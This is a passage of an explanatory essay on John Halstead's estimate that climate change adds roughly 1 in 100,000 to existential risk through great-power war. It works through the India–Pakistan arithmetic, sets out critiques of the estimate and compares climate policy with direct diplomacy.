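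Members of the public are much gloomier. In two online surveys in 2018 that Rendall cites, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent, though some may have been thinking of terrorism. In the 1980s, 44 per cent of a group of students at the University of New Hampshire thought a nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not.

### Halstead's estimate for climate change

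Halstead is one of the few people to have put a number on the danger that climate change adds through great-power war. His best guess is that there is about a 1 in 100,000 chance of climate change causing human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, by this route. He found it hard to get above 1 in 1,000 even on pessimistic assumptions. He says reliable estimates are extremely difficult because researchers have written almost nothing about several of the steps involved, and warns that his model may give a false impression of precision.

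He first asked what drives each rivalry. He thought the rivalry between the United States and China came mainly from China's rise and disputed territory such as Taiwan, and that climate change could have little effect on either. People disagree over whether the danger between the United States and Russia comes from NATO's expansion or from Russian nationalism, but he thought climate change hardly mattered either way. He therefore assigned all of the added risk to India's rivalries with Pakistan and China. About 40 per cent of workers in both India and Pakistan are in farming, which makes those countries more exposed to climate change.

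His pessimistic figure assumes that climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them this century. Multiplying these gives

1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15,

so climate change would account for about 7 per cent of the risk of an India–Pakistan war. That is close to the extra tenth in the first table. Such a war would then have to lead to an existential catastrophe. Halstead reports that Clare put the chance of one through great-power war this century at 1 to 2 per cent, mostly because rival states might build engineered diseases, dangerous AI or weapons nobody has yet thought of. Nuclear war contributes little to that figure because it seems very unlikely to kill everyone. If India and Pakistan accounted for a fifth of the danger, climate change would add

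1.5% × 1/5 × 1/15 = 0.02%,

or 1 in 5,000. Halstead's pessimistic total is higher because it includes other assumptions, and India's rivalry with China.

The same assumptions allow a much larger chance of war. If the chance of a full-scale war between India and Pakistan this century were 30 per cent, climate change would account for 2 percentage points of that, or a 1 in 50 chance of war. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. A war that killed millions would add very little to that estimate, so anyone who quotes the figure as the chance of a climate war is misreading it.

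Some of Halstead's reasons have also weakened. He cited the Indus commission's survival through two wars as evidence that countries tend to cooperate over water, but India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in 2025. He doubted that climate change would alter the balance between China and India because China's income per person was ten times India's and its economy was growing much faster. The income gap is in fact about fivefold, and India has grown faster than China in recent years. But doubling climate change's share of the risk would only double his best guess, to 1 in 50,000.

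His treatment of economic damage is more open to question. He looked at three studies of how much 4°C of warming would reduce income per person in India by 2100, compared with a world without climate change. Two estimated a loss of 8 and 15 per cent, and the third 80 per cent. He trusted the first two more, though he thought they could be too low by a factor of two to four. He then argued that since 4°C of warming has only about a 5 per cent chance on current policy, even a loss of 40 per cent would average out at 2 per cent. But a 40 per cent loss might raise the risk of war by far more than 20 times as much as a 2 per cent loss would. Even so, all three studies project that Indians will be much richer in 2100 than today, which is some reason to expect less desperation than the percentages suggest.

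80,000 Hours' *Climate change problem profile* gives a similar guess, that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks. This is weak confirmation because 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, belongs to the same effective-altruism movement as Halstead and Clare.

### Making other crises worse

Halstead's critics can accept everything he wrote about water and still think he missed the main risk, which is that climate change makes crises that begin for other reasons more likely to escalate. For example, a confrontation over Taiwan might come in a year of failed harvests, when governments were already blaming each other for export bans and their leaders had less time and money to spare.

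The objection has some force against Halstead's arithmetic, because he set the effect on the American rivalries with China and Russia at zero. If those rivalries account for four-fifths of Clare's 1.5 per cent, and climate change raises that part by only a hundredth, the added risk would be about 1 in 8,000, twelve times Halstead's best guess. No study could detect an effect that small, so the evidence cannot show whether it exists.

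Climate change might worsen other quarrels by making civil wars more likely, and this effect is easier to estimate. Halstead cites a 2008 study by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, who found that a civil war in one of two countries raised the probability of a military dispute between them by 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of being in civil war in a given year, and climate change raises that by a third, to about 27 per cent. If a civil war makes a dispute 65 per cent more likely, the average risk of a dispute rises by about 4 per cent, less than half of the extra tenth. Many disputes also end without a war.

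Halstead agrees that climate change clearly adds to the danger, but he thinks the effect is small. He replies that the other great risks have indirect effects too, and that larger direct risks should usually have larger indirect ones. He therefore recommends that anyone who wants to prevent a great-power war work directly on the rivalries by deterring attacks on disputed territory without provoking a spiral of hostility, avoiding arms races, controlling new weapons and planning for shifts in power.

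The formula supports him. If the yearly risk is 1.1 per cent, of which climate stress contributes 0.1 percentage points, the total risk over 75 years is 56 per cent. Removing all of the climate stress would lower that to 52.9 per cent, while diplomacy that cut the whole yearly risk by a tenth would lower it to 52.6 per cent. No policy can now remove all of the climate stress, and cuts in emissions take decades to have much effect, whereas a direct line between two capitals can help in the next crisis. The comparison would change if climate stress multiplied the risk several times in the worst years, but nobody has evidence that it would.

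His advice is about where an extra donation or career would do the most good, given that the world already spends far more on climate change than on preventing nuclear war. He does not argue that governments should neglect emissions, which they have many other reasons to cut. Some measures help with both problems. If India and Pakistan resumed their regular exchange of river data, villages would have more warning of floods and the two governments would have one less reason to suspect each other.
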